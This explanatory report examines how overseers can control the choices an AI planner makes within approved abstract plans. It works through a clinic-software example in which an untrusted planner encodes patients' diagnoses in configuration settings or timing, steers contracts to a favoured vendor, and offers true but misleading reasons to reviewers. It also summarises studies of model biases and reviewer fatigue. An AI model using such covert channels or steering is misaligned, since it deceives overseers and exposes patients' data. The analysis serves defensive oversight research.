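# Overseer control of the choices left open in AI-generated plans

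## What does approving an abstract plan leave undecided?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching, writing files, running code and placing orders. People who give an agent a long task often want to see a plan first, so the agent writes one and starts work once a person has approved it. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research system in which the user edits the agent's plan on screen and then presses "Accept Plan".

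An abstract plan does not specify everything the agent will do. A dozen venues might fit "Book a venue for sixty people near the station", and a person who approves that plan has not approved any particular one. The agent that wrote the plan usually makes the choice, and if it has an aim of its own, it can pick a venue that serves that aim while still following the plan exactly.

### The basic terms

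The *planner* is the AI system that proposes a plan and fills in the details unless someone prevents it. This report does not assume that the planner is trustworthy. The *overseer* is the person, team or trusted process that approves plans and sets the rules for completing them, such as an IT manager who signs off on a change of software.

An *abstract plan*, such as "get from Leeds to Lyon by Friday", leaves some details undecided. *Refinement* means replacing an abstract step with a more detailed one that still satisfies the abstract description, such as "take the Thursday train through Paris". The detailed step may itself be abstract, for example by not specifying a seat, so refinement can take several rounds. The term comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009)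 illustrates refinement with the whole-number square root. The specification requires that the answer's square be at most n and that the square of the next number up be greater than n. The developer chooses how to compute the answer.

A square root has one right answer, so the developer can choose only the method. Plans usually leave more open. A *residual choice* is a choice among details that all fit what the overseer approved, and the *menu* is the set of acceptable options. If the plan is to "hire a certified electrician" and the town has six, those six are the menu.

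A *leak* is information that an observer can infer from how someone made a residual choice. If a hotel gives returning guests the top floor, anyone who sees a guest's room number can tell whether that guest has stayed before. *Steering* means making residual choices to favour an aim the overseer did not approve. An office assistant is steering if they are allowed to order lunch from any nearby café but always order from a cousin's.

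### Why overseers approve plans in the abstract

Overseers can't practically insist on full detail before approving a plan, because a fully detailed plan is too long to read. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents daily or nearly so. Their runs lasted from under half an hour to more than 19 hours, and making sense of a finished run typically took them between half an hour and more than two hours. All twelve still described difficulty recovering what the agent had decided and why. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for humans to approve each action once the chains of actions grow long, and recommends human decisions at defined points instead. Some details also depend on facts that nobody has on the day of approval, such as which receptionist will be on leave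 in March or which data centre will have room when the contract starts. A plan that fixed these details in advance would need revising as soon as the facts were known.

Habit and workload also lead users to leave choices to the agent. Users tend to give agents short prompts that leave much of the task unspecified (*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, 2026), so the plan starts out abstract. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company, and found that they settle for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some take passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct. That is a reasonable shortcut for finding bugs, but if every option the plan leaves open would pass the tests, a pass doesn't show why the agent chose this one.

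In a hypothetical example from Suh and colleagues, a researcher asks an agent why a certain prompting technique helps on some benchmarks and fails on others. By morning the agent has processed more than 120 papers and run 46 experiments. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring threshold that throws out partly correct answers. The researcher had neither approved nor forbidden either decision, but anyone interpreting the findings needs to know about both.

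### The running example

A group of five clinics wants new appointment software. The overseer approves the planner's proposal to pick a qualified vendor, migrate the clinics one by one, and configure the system. Eight vendors qualify, and the software can run in any of four hosting regions. The clinics can migrate in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The software also has ten on/off settings, such as whether the calendar opens on the week or the day and whether the waiting list sorts by surname. For each setting, either option would be acceptable.

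| Residual choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 8 | 3.0 |
| Hosting region | 4 | 2.0 |
| Order of the clinics | 120 | 6.9 |
| Ten settings | 1,024 | 10.0 |
| All together | 3,932,160 | 21.9 |

A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question, and a choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits. Bits add when the numbers of options multiply, so the approved plan has 8 × 4 × 120 × 1,024 = 3,932,160 completions, or about 21.9 bits of choice. The example assumes that the choices are independent, i.e. that every vendor offers every region and no clinic has to go first. In practice, some combinations would be ruled out, but real software may well have hundreds of settings, which would raise the total.

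### A leak and a case of steering

Suppose the vendor receives names and appointment times but no medical records. The planner can read the records because it works inside the clinics' own systems, and the vendor can read the ten settings because they are stored on its servers. If the planner and someone at the vendor have the same list of ten patients, the planner can turn each setting on if the corresponding patient has a particular diagnosis and off if not. The person at the vendor can then tell from the settings which of the ten patients have the diagnosis. The software still works normally, and an overseer who compares the configuration with the plan finds nothing wrong. A filter that checks outgoing traffic for medical records detects nothing either, because no record leaves the network.

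The planner could send more by using the other choices as well. If this vendor is the intended reader, the choice of vendor is fixed, which leaves 4 × 120 × 1,024 = 491,520 combinations, or 18.9 bits. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take fourteen such plans.

Jaeger and Hardin built a leak of this kind into a login program. The specification required one operation to return the list of accounts but did not fix its order. A malicious developer could therefore return the list in ascending order if the administrator's password came before a certain guess, and in descending order otherwise. An attacker who repeats the request with different guesses can soon narrow down the password. The developer can still deliver a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox, because a valid refinement of a secure specification can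 be insecure. The order of the clinics could leak information in the same way, with 120 possible orders instead of the two used in the login program.

A planner can use the choices left open to it to steer outcomes, even if no one is reading those choices for a hidden message. Suppose it works for forty clinic groups and picks the same vendor out of eight every time because it favours that vendor. The vendor is qualified, so no single contract is objectionable, but together the contracts give one firm the business of all forty groups, which no overseer approved.

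The number of bits left open is a fairly good measure of how much information the choices could leak, but a poor measure of how much they could steer the outcome. For example, the ten settings account for nearly half of the 21.9 bits, though hardly any money depends on them, while most of the budget depends on the choice of vendor, which accounts for three bits.

The alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute describes both harms in *Unexploitable search* (2025) as the exploitable search problem. An AI system is given a task with many correct solutions and scores close to the best achievable on whatever the overseer measures. Within that limit, it may choose solutions that maximise a secret second reward (steering) or that carry hidden information (a leak). The team cares mostly about the secret reward, but suggests that preventing leaks would roughly solve that problem too, because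 a system that can't put messages into its choices would struggle to use them for any other purpose. The solution is only rough because a choice that is the same every time gives an observer no new information but can still send every contract to one vendor.

### Breaking the plan and exploiting its open choices

The planner could also break the plan by signing with an unqualified vendor, moving two clinics on the same night, or never configuring the system. Ordinary checking can catch these violations because the record of what happened would contradict the plan.

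*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of behaviour in seven language models, all since superseded. When a request for code left the choice of provider open, the models relied heavily on a few providers. In speech recognition tasks, for example, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's answers used Google's services. When users supplied code that already relied on a particular service, the models replaced it with another provider's service, unasked, in about 2% of 571,057 responses. These swaps were violations. Comparing the old file with the new one would expose them, but someone has to make that comparison, and 87% of participants in the paper's human study did not directly notice the swap.

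Checking what happened against the approved plan cannot test a residual choice, because all 3,932,160 completions comply with the plan. Improving a checker of this type could make it faster, but it would still return the same verdict for every completion.

The distinction is less clear when the options differ in quality. *Unexploitable search* gives the example of an AI system that advises researchers on which experiments to run. The advice it gives is sound, but it systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that this is ordinary underperformance, because an overseer comparing two answers would prefer the one that mentions what the researchers missed, provided the overseer can recognise the issue. Someone replied on the team's behalf that some real harms are hard to explain to a human, and that others build up over many steps, each of which passes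 inspection.

Both sides seem right about different cases, depending on what the overseer can judge. If one of the eight vendors charged double and the overseer would have rejected it on seeing the price, it should never have been an option. Choosing it would then be bad work or a sign of a badly written plan, and better review would help. In the running example, however, all eight vendors are acceptable on everything the overseer can assess.

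### Deliberate misuse and unintended habit

Most measured cases of lopsided choice require no hidden aim. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) showed three commercial language models ten skincare products with the same rating, price, number of reviews and description. One had a real brand name and nine had invented ones. An unbiased choice would pick the real brand about 10% of the time, but the models picked it in all 670 valid trials. The preference was weak, though. Chu and Hou estimate that an advantage of 0.075 stars was enough for an unknown brand to win half of its head-to-head comparisons. The brand name works as a tiebreaker, which is a problem for anyone who approves abstract plans, because the acceptable options a plan leaves open are nearly tied.

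An option's position can also influence choices that the instructions leave open. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) had AI shopping agents choose among eight products, the same as the number of vendors in the running example. The newest models tested made almost no errors when the instructions fixed a budget, colour or brand. But they favoured products in the top row of the page, and telling them to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. An agent can therefore follow its instructions and still be far from neutral about what they leave open. These preferences can also change between model versions. In one case, a routine update moved the preference from the bottom row to the top. In the simulated markets of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents mostly took the first acceptable offer, and the second and third offers often won between 0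 and 7% of the time.

A pattern in a model's choices looks more suspicious when it benefits the model's maker. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 kinds of programming task for which several cloud providers sell comparable services. They then compared models tied to one of those providers with three unaffiliated models. In the strongest case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google services 18.8 percentage points more often than the unaffiliated models did when answering single prompts, and 39.2 points more often when working as an agent on a whole set of files. Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini's first file used Google, later files with unrelated tasks also used it 90.3% of the time. Catal and colleagues warn against reading any of this as evidence of intent, since they measured which services the models chose, not why.

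Habit can also cause leaks. If a planner switches on large-print letters wherever the records show many elderly patients, the setting is meant to help those patients, but it also tells the vendor something about who attends each clinic.

The planner's motive matters to the overseer mainly because it affects how robust a remedy must be. A clinic group that ends up with the favoured vendor is in the same position whether the planner schemed or just knew the name, and the available remedies change how the choice is made, whatever the motive. But a planner that steers on purpose may look for gaps in the remedy, whereas a habit won't change until the planner is next updated.

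An overseer has four ways to control the choices that an approved plan leaves open. The first is re-approval, in which the overseer reviews the plan again at each level of refinement so that fewer choices stay open. The second is to replace the planner's selection with either a canonical rule, fixed in advance, that picks exactly one option from any menu, or random bits that the planner can neither choose nor predict. The third is to have a trusted component, such as a person, a simple program or a weaker model, fill in the details instead of the planner. The fourth is to let the planner choose and monitor its choices across many plans, comparing them with a reference distribution, which is how often each option would come up if nobody were steering the choices.

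## Why does approving the abstract plan not protect the details?

An overseer who approves an abstract plan also approves every valid way of completing it, including those that reveal a secret. Computer scientists ran into this problem, called the refinement paradox, in the late 1980s. They had hoped to prove that a specification protects a secret and then apply that proof to any program refined from it.

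### The refinement paradox

Approving an abstract plan doesn't protect its details, a problem that Morgan, in *The Shadow Knows* (2006), traces to a 1988 conference paper by Jacob. Morgan shows why with two one-line programs. Each has two variables. Anyone can read v, but an observer can't read h, which holds the secret. Suppose both take values from the set T, the whole numbers from 0 to 9.

The specification is "choose v from T". Nothing in it connects v to h, so an observer who later sees that v is 7 learns nothing about h.

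A developer then replaces the specification with "set v to h". A refinement is valid if the specification could have produced every result that the new program can produce. This one is valid because h is always a number from 0 to 9 and the specification allowed v to be any of those. The developer has only settled a choice that the specification left open. But an observer who knows the program and sees that v is 7 now knows that h is 7.

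The leak through the clinics' software has the same form. Here v is the ten settings, T is the 1,024 ways of setting them, and h is the ten patients' diagnoses.

*How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (Morgan, 2009) gives another version of the paradox, in which nobody copies anything. Classical refinement lets a developer take a secret that could have either of two values and fix it to one of them, so it is no longer secret. Suppose a plan says to keep the spare server keys at one of two clinics. A planner that always uses the first clinic is following the plan, but anyone who knows this habit knows where the keys are.

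### Which properties survive refinement

A run is one complete course of events, from the first step of the plan to the last. The abstract plan allows a large set of runs, and a refinement keeps only some of them.

"No clinic closes for more than a day" is a property of single runs, so anyone can check it by watching one run. If it holds in every run the plan allows, it also holds in every run that remains after refinement. Engineers rely on this when they prove a design safe before working out the details. Jaeger and Hardin observe that safety properties generally survive refinement, but security properties do not.

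Secrecy isn't a property of single runs. Take one patient and one setting, which the vendor can see:

| Patient has the diagnosis | Setting | Does the plan allow it? | Does a leaking planner keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Off | Yes | No |
| No | On | Yes | No |
| No | Off | Yes | Yes |

Under the abstract plan, the setting can be on whether or not the patient has the diagnosis, so someone at the vendor who sees it on can't tell which is true. The diagnosis stays secret because each run has a counterpart that looks the same to the vendor but has a different diagnosis. The leaking planner removes the counterparts, so the setting reveals the diagnosis. The plan allowed both of the remaining runs, so an inspector who examined either one would find it acceptable.

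Whether selection is impartial also depends on more than one run. If the overseer wants each of the eight vendors to have an equal chance, the requirement is about how often each vendor is chosen across runs, so a single contract can't satisfy or violate it. A planner that always picks the same vendor rules out seven eighths of the allowed runs, but every run it still produces is allowed.

The wording of the plan makes some difference. McIver and Morgan, in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, contrast a free choice with a coin toss that is part of the specification. A developer may refine "set s to 0 or 1" into "set s to 1", but may not do the same with "toss a fair coin to set s", because that specification guarantees a 0 with probability one half and "set s to 1" never produces one. So if an overseer writes "draw the vendor by lot", favouring a vendor breaches the plan. The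 breach would still be hard to prove, since any of the eight vendors could have won a fair draw.

### Is it really a paradox?

Some researchers who study the problem think its name overstates it. McIver and Morgan say it is no paradox, only a reminder that refinement preserves some properties and not others. It doesn't preserve speed, for example. A slow program can be a valid refinement of a specification that a fast program could also have implemented.

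Jaeger and Hardin similarly argue that a refinement check tests a program's results, whereas confidentiality restricts how the program reaches them, in this case by forbidding it to consult the secret. They add that refinement preserves the properties a specification describes, which differ from properties of the specification itself. The observer's ignorance is of the second kind, since it is true of the specification but was never written down as a requirement.

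This seems right mathematically, and it also shows the overseer's mistake. Someone who reads "choose the ten settings" and sees no danger to patient records is assuming a restriction that isn't in the plan. The overseer could add one, such as "no setting may depend on a patient record". That would make the leak a violation, but it wouldn't help anyone detect it, because a finished configuration looks the same whether or not the planner consulted the records.

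### Why secrecy and observable free choice conflict

One response is to define secrecy strictly enough that every refinement preserves it. Any such definition has to reject specifications that leave open a choice whose result an observer can see.

Suppose a definition of secrecy accepts a specification that lets someone publish either 0 or 1. One valid refinement publishes 0 when the secret is "no" and 1 when it is "yes", which leaks the secret. If the definition accepts this program, it doesn't define secrecy, and if it rejects the program, refinement doesn't preserve the property it defines. The definition can avoid both problems only by rejecting the original specification, even though many of its refinements are harmless.

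Roscoe drew this conclusion in the 1990s. McIver and Morgan quote his remark that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it is allowed to behave insecurely. He proposed requiring that everything a low-security user can observe be deterministic, meaning that the specification leaves no choice about it. The security proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel also rules out visible free choice. Researchers can then machine-check that security carries over from the abstract description to the implementation, as in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025).

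In the clinics case, Roscoe's rule would forbid the overseer to approve "choose the ten settings" at all if the vendor can read the settings. This is a serious drawback, because the plan's whole purpose was to leave such choices open.

In *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong found a way to allow some observable choice. They start from a program that reads a secret and then outputs either 0 or 1. The program is secure if a coin toss decides the output, but it may leak the secret if the output depends on it, which they call a refinement attack. To exclude such attacks, they consider only refinements in which every choice is settled as if before the program started. In their model, the program takes the next entry from a prepared list of zeros and ones each time it reaches a free choice.

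Even a list prepared in advance can leak the secret, though. Suppose the list begins 1, 0 and the secret is either 0 or 1. When the secret is 0, the program first makes a private choice that has no effect. This uses up the 1, so the program then publishes 0. When the secret is 1, the program skips the private choice and publishes 1. In both cases the published number equals the secret, although nobody consulted the secret when preparing the list. O'Neill and colleagues prevent this leak by using separate lists for private and public choices.

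For the clinics, this would mean choosing the settings before the planner opens a patient record. That works for choices that can be made early, but plans often leave details open because those details depend on facts nobody has yet. The model of O'Neill and colleagues can't represent choices that depend on what happens during the run.

### What the chooser knows

The leak in the running example requires a planner that can read the records. In Morgan's example 1.4, the chooser can't see the secret, h. The program first sets h to 0 or 1 in a single step that nobody can look inside. Someone then chooses between "set v to 0" and "set v to 1". However they choose, an observer who sees v learns nothing about h, because the chooser didn't know h. If a contractor without access to patient records configured the clinics' software, the settings couldn't encode the diagnoses.

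The options themselves also must not depend on the secret. In another of Morgan's examples, the chooser again doesn't know h but has to pick either "set v to h" or "set v to 1 − h". The observer can see which instruction ran, so they can work out h from v. The clinics would have this problem if one setting let the contractor sort the public waiting list by either surname or urgency of diagnosis. A contractor who knew nothing about any patient could reveal the order of urgency for all of them by choosing to sort by urgency.

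Ordinary models of programs don't record what a chooser can see. McIver and Morgan compare two instructions, "always set l to 0, or always set l to 1" and "always set l to either 0 or 1", where l is a variable that anyone can read. These models treat the two as identical. The first is safe because l stays the same whatever the secret is, but the second lets a developer copy the secret into l. If a fair coin decides the secret, l matches it exactly half the time under the first instruction. Under the second, l may never match the secret, which reveals it just as fully as always matching.

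A chooser who can't see the secret may still expose it if the plan relies on the choice to hide it. Suppose the clinics publish the length of their waiting lists each week, and the plan tells the planner to add some number between −5 and 5 so that outsiders can't learn the exact figure. A planner that always adds 0 follows the plan without consulting any data, but it publishes the exact figure.

Van der Meyden and Zhang, in *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers* (2013), studied a related problem for schedulers, the components that decide which user of a shared system acts next. They mostly considered schedulers whose decisions don't depend on what the confidential user does, so the scheduler itself leaks nothing. Even so, among the security conditions based on what an observer could deduce, only the versions that required the system to stay secure if the observer learned the schedule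 survived refinement. If a secret is safe only because outsiders can't predict a choice, it stops being safe when whoever makes that choice becomes predictable.

A planner that knows in advance how its choices will be masked can still use them to send a message. O'Neill and colleagues discuss a program, due to Wittbold and Johnson, that hides each confidential bit by combining it with a random one. It publishes 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ, so outsiders learn nothing about the confidential bit from the output alone. But the program shows the user the random bit before they enter the confidential one. The user can then choose the bit that produces the output they want, sending outsiders one bit per round.

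### Morgan's repair

Morgan changes the definition of refinement instead of banning observable free choice. Alongside v and h, he tracks the set of values that h might still have as far as the observer can tell, which he calls the shadow of h.

Suppose h is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the shadow is {0, 1, 2, 3}. The program sets v to the remainder when h is divided by 2. If the observer sees 0, they know h is even, and the shadow shrinks to {0, 2}. Overwriting v doesn't enlarge the shadow again, because Morgan assumes that observers remember everything they have seen. In the clinics, a planner that switches a setting on for an hour and then restores it has still sent its message to anyone who was watching.

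Morgan's rule requires that, for every outcome the new program can produce, the specification has an outcome with the same v and h whose shadow is contained in the new program's shadow. A refinement can therefore reduce what the observer knows, compared with the specification, but never increase it.

This excludes the paradox. "Choose v from T" leaves the observer's shadow for h unchanged, say at {0, 1, …, 9}. If h is 7, "set v to h" shrinks the shadow to {7}, so Morgan rejects the refinement. If all 1,024 patterns of diagnosis were possible at the start, each setting that copies a diagnosis would halve the shadow, and after ten such settings only one pattern would remain.

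A rule that rejected every refinement would also protect secrets, so Morgan had to show that his rule allows useful work. All refinements that don't involve hidden variables remain valid, so developers don't have to search a whole program for secrets each time they change a line. He also derived a well-known protocol, the dining cryptographers, under the new rule. Three cryptographers learn that someone has paid for their dinner and want to know whether it was one of them, without finding out which. Each pair tosses a coin that the third can't see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see differ, or says the opposite if they paid. An odd number of "differ" announcements shows that one of them paid without revealing who.

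Morgan then tried a version that uses ordinary addition and subtraction. Each cryptographer adds one coin, subtracts the other, and adds 1 if they paid. The three announcements still combine to give the right answer, so the traditional rules allow this version. But a cryptographer who paid and whose coins are 1 and 0 may announce a 2, which nobody who hadn't paid could announce, so the new rule forbids it. A reviewer who tested only the final answer would see no difference between the two versions.

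The rule compares a program with its specification and doesn't certify either as secure. If the overseer approves a plan that publishes the diagnoses, a refinement that also publishes them will pass. Morgan's 2006 version also leaves out loops, programs that run side by side, and probability.

A shadow records which values are possible but not how likely they are, and this omission matters most when the planner is untrusted. O'Neill and colleagues describe a program that outputs 0 with probability 99% if the secret is even and 1% if it is odd. Both outputs are possible whether the secret is even or odd, so an observer can never rule out either case, but they can guess which it is correctly 99 times in 100. A planner could make its settings slightly unreliable in the same way.

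The repair also does not prevent steering. Under Morgan's rule, "Set v to 3" is a valid refinement of "choose v from T" because it never mentions the secret. A planner that gives every contract to the same vendor passes for the same reason.

### How much can the planner leak?

McIver and Morgan measure a leak in bits, as the observer's uncertainty about the secret before the program runs minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A secret with N equally likely values starts at log₂ N bits, and a secret the observer knows has 0. They then take the worst case over all starting probabilities and all ways of settling the free choices.

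By this measure, publishing whether a number is odd or even leaks at most one bit, while copying a secret into a visible variable can leak all of it. A free choice can leak at most the number of bits needed to specify the chosen option, and no more than the secret contains. If one observer sees the plans of all forty clinic groups, the limit rises from 21.9 bits to about 876.

The measure also covers the unreliable settings that a shadow misses. If a patient is equally likely to have the diagnosis or not, a setting that matches the truth 99% of the time carries about 0.92 bits of information about the diagnosis, out of a possible 1. By using such settings, the planner loses only about 8% of its capacity, and no setting proves whether the patient has the diagnosis.

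These limits hold only if the overseer has counted all the choices. Jaeger and Hardin tried to repair their leaky login program by requiring that the order of the account list depend only on the accounts. They then wrote another valid refinement, which returns the list in the required order but waits for a time that depends on the administrator's password. In the clinics, a step that the planner may carry out at any time on Monday has 86,400 possible starting seconds. If the vendor's log records the starting second, that step can carry 16.4 bits, more than all ten settings combined.

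### How far can the planner steer?

One can measure steering by taking an outcome the planner might want and asking how often it would occur if nobody were steering. The rarer the outcomes the planner can produce at will, the more control it has.

Suppose one vendor's software has a fault that exposes the appointment book on the public web, but only in one of the four hosting regions and only when three of the ten settings are in particular positions. The planner knows this, but the overseer doesn't. The vendor is qualified, the region is acceptable, and nobody reviewing the plan would see a problem with either position of any setting.

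If someone picked the details by a uniform draw, in which every option is equally likely, the probability of the harmful combination would be

1/8 × 1/4 × (1/2)³ = 1/256.

Across forty clinic groups, random draws would have about a 14% chance of including the fault at least once. A planner optimizing for the fault can include it every time without repeating a plan, because the order of the clinics and the other seven settings are still free. That leaves 120 × 128 = 15,360 completions that contain the fault, so each of the forty groups could receive a different one.

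## Does approving every level of detail solve the problem?

An overseer can approve the details as well as the abstract plan. This lets the overseer catch details that break the plan and rule out options they dislike, but the planner still chooses among the options the overseer would accept. Approving every detail is also slow, and studies of human reviewers suggest that they pay less attention as the number of reviews grows.

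### How re-approval works

In re-approval, the planner expands each approved step by one level of detail. The overseer compares every new step with the step it came from, then approves it or sends it back to the planner. Work stops until they approve it. This repeats until every step is detailed enough to carry out. In some coding tools, the user similarly approves a list of requirements, then a design, then a list of tasks.

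For the clinics, "configure the system" might become five steps covering the calendar, the waiting list, text reminders, staff accounts and reports. After the overseer approves those, the calendar step might become five more steps, including "open the calendar on the week".

Re-approval works well for facts that nobody knew when the overseer approved the abstract plan, because the overseer sees each detail just before the planner acts on it. It can also reduce the planner's options. If the overseer learns that two of the four hosting regions are abroad and rejects them, the planner has one bit of choice over the region instead of two.

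The overseer has to stop at some level of detail, and the planner controls everything below it. For example, "Migrate the first clinic on Monday" leaves the exact start time open. If the overseer approves that too, the planner can still choose the order in which it copies the patients' names.

### Whether a detail is acceptable and why the planner chose it

A reviewer who reads "sign with vendor C" can check the vendor's qualifications and price and find nothing wrong, as they would with any of the eight vendors. This check can't reveal steering, because a planner that steers within an approved plan proposes only acceptable details. To detect steering, the reviewer needs to know why the planner chose vendor C over the other seven.

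A reviewer can't judge the reason for a choice without knowing the alternatives. Someone who sees only vendor C can't tell whether it was the only qualified vendor or one of eight. But if the planner lists the alternatives, it can leave out strong competitors or pad the list with weak ones. To get a reliable list, the overseer has to compile it independently, which means repeating some of the work they delegated.

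A complete menu makes some bad choices obvious. If vendor D offers the same service for half the price, the reviewer will want to know why the planner passed it over. When the options are nearly tied, however, the planner can usually find a true reason for whichever one it wants. Suppose ten considerations sound relevant, such as the distance to the vendor's support office or the age of the company, and each one ranks the eight vendors in a random order, independently of the others. The chance that a given vendor comes top on at least one of them is

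1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

With twenty considerations it rises to 93%. The planner can then cite the consideration that favours its vendor without telling the reviewer anything false. The overseer could prevent this by naming the deciding consideration before seeing any proposal, but then the planner would no longer be making the choice.

Asking the planner for its reasons is no better at preventing leaks. If it makes the calendar open in week view because a certain patient has a diagnosis, it can still say that receptionists like to see the week ahead, which may well be true.

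### What does it cost?

Suppose the overall goal splits into five steps, each of those into five more, and each of those into five again.

| Level | New steps to review | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 25 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 3 | 125 | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| Total | 155 | 7 hours 45 minutes |

The overseer would spend 7.75 hours on one plan, about four fifths of it at the lowest level. A fourth level would add 625 reviews and bring the total to 39 hours.

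An overseer can check one proposed detail against the step above it in three minutes, but comparing it with its alternatives takes longer. If every step had four options and the overseer spent three minutes on each option, the 155 reviews would take 31 hours, not counting the time needed to list the options.

The planner also has to stop and wait for approval at least three times if it submits each level as a batch, and it may have to stop 155 times if it submits steps one at a time. At three minutes per step, an overseer who approves plans for forty clinic groups would need 310 hours, or nearly eight forty-hour weeks.

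### How closely do people review AI-written code?

Code review is the best-documented case of people approving detailed work by AI systems. When a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, a colleague usually reads it before it is added to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

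By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Automated reviewers made up for much of the decline in human review, with their coverage rising from about 19% to 84%.

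The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which suggests that thinner review did not cause a sudden drop in quality. This result is weak evidence about steering, because programmers have little reason to undo a change that works. The study also covers only one company, which had an unusually strong push to adopt AI, and counting reversals can miss problems that take longer to appear.

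Reviewers at this company did not neglect AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. After the June 2025 announcement, the AI-labelled ones also drew about 9% more human comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those written by people.

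Other data are less encouraging. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, nobody but the contributor had reviewed or commented on 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers in 224 organisations typically looked at a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor eliminated it. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of pull request, including those with no trace of AI.

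It is unclear whether people review AI-written code less carefully than other code. There is stronger evidence that the amount people have to review matters, and re-approval increases that amount by design.

### How well do people judge plans and steps?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 248 people recruited online. An AI assistant planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, including a currency exchange, a flight booking and a trip to Japan. Three of the six plans had flaws. The four groups of participants differed in whether they could edit the plan and whether they approved or corrected each action as the assistant carried it out.

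Participants also said whether they trusted each plan. The researchers counted an answer as correct if someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups scored about 50%, the same as a person would score by trusting every plan, since half were sound. On the flawed plans, the groups' scores ranged from 3% to 27%. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

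Letting people edit the plans slightly lowered the quality of the sound ones, from 5.0 on a five-point scale to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing clearly improved only one flawed plan, for the currency exchange, where the assistant had put two transactions into a step that could carry out only one. Nobody completed that task correctly without editing, while between 10% and 13% did with it.

Approving each action produced a clear improvement only in the trip to Japan. The assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving each action raised the share of correct results from about 5% to 23%, so most were still wrong. Choosing an itinerary resembles making a residual choice, but this was an easier test than steering would be, because the wrong itineraries contradicted written instructions.

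People who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who approved actions reported more effort. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. Newer systems would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but reviewers wouldn't necessarily be better at noticing the ones that remain. The participants were paid volunteers handling imaginary money, so an overseer responsible for a real contract may read more carefully.

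### What happens when approvals become routine?

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of them are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

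Tests with dangerous commands are more informative. According to the software site Hyrax, which summarises Anthropic's data, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most manual approvals with that classifier, so independent tests would be valuable.

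Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve requests by reflex. Some of the difference must arise because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder. But if Hyrax is even partly right, people review best at the level where they have the fewest reviews.

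In the example with 155 reviews, the 105 after the fiftieth would all be at the lowest level. An overseer who did all 155 in one sitting and tired as quickly as Anthropic's testers would catch only about one in twenty of the dangerous steps in those 105.

These requests also show the user one proposed command without listing others that would have done the job. The user can judge whether the command is safe, but has little basis for asking why the agent chose it.

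### Could the overseer review only some of the steps?

An overseer can save time by reviewing only the branches with the highest stakes. Checking all five top-level steps and then every step beneath one of them takes 5 + 5 + 25 = 35 reviews, or an hour and three quarters, but leaves the other 120 steps unread.

This works if the overseer can tell which choices have high stakes. Money is fairly easy to trace, so the choice of vendor would get a full review. The ten on/off settings probably would not, so both the leaked diagnoses and the hidden software fault from the earlier examples could get through. A planner that knows which branches the overseer skips can put its message in those branches.

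Random sampling avoids that weakness, as long as the planner can't predict the sample. Reviewing a random fifth of the 155 steps means 31 reviews, which take about an hour and a half. The planner then faces a 20% chance that the overseer will review any given step.

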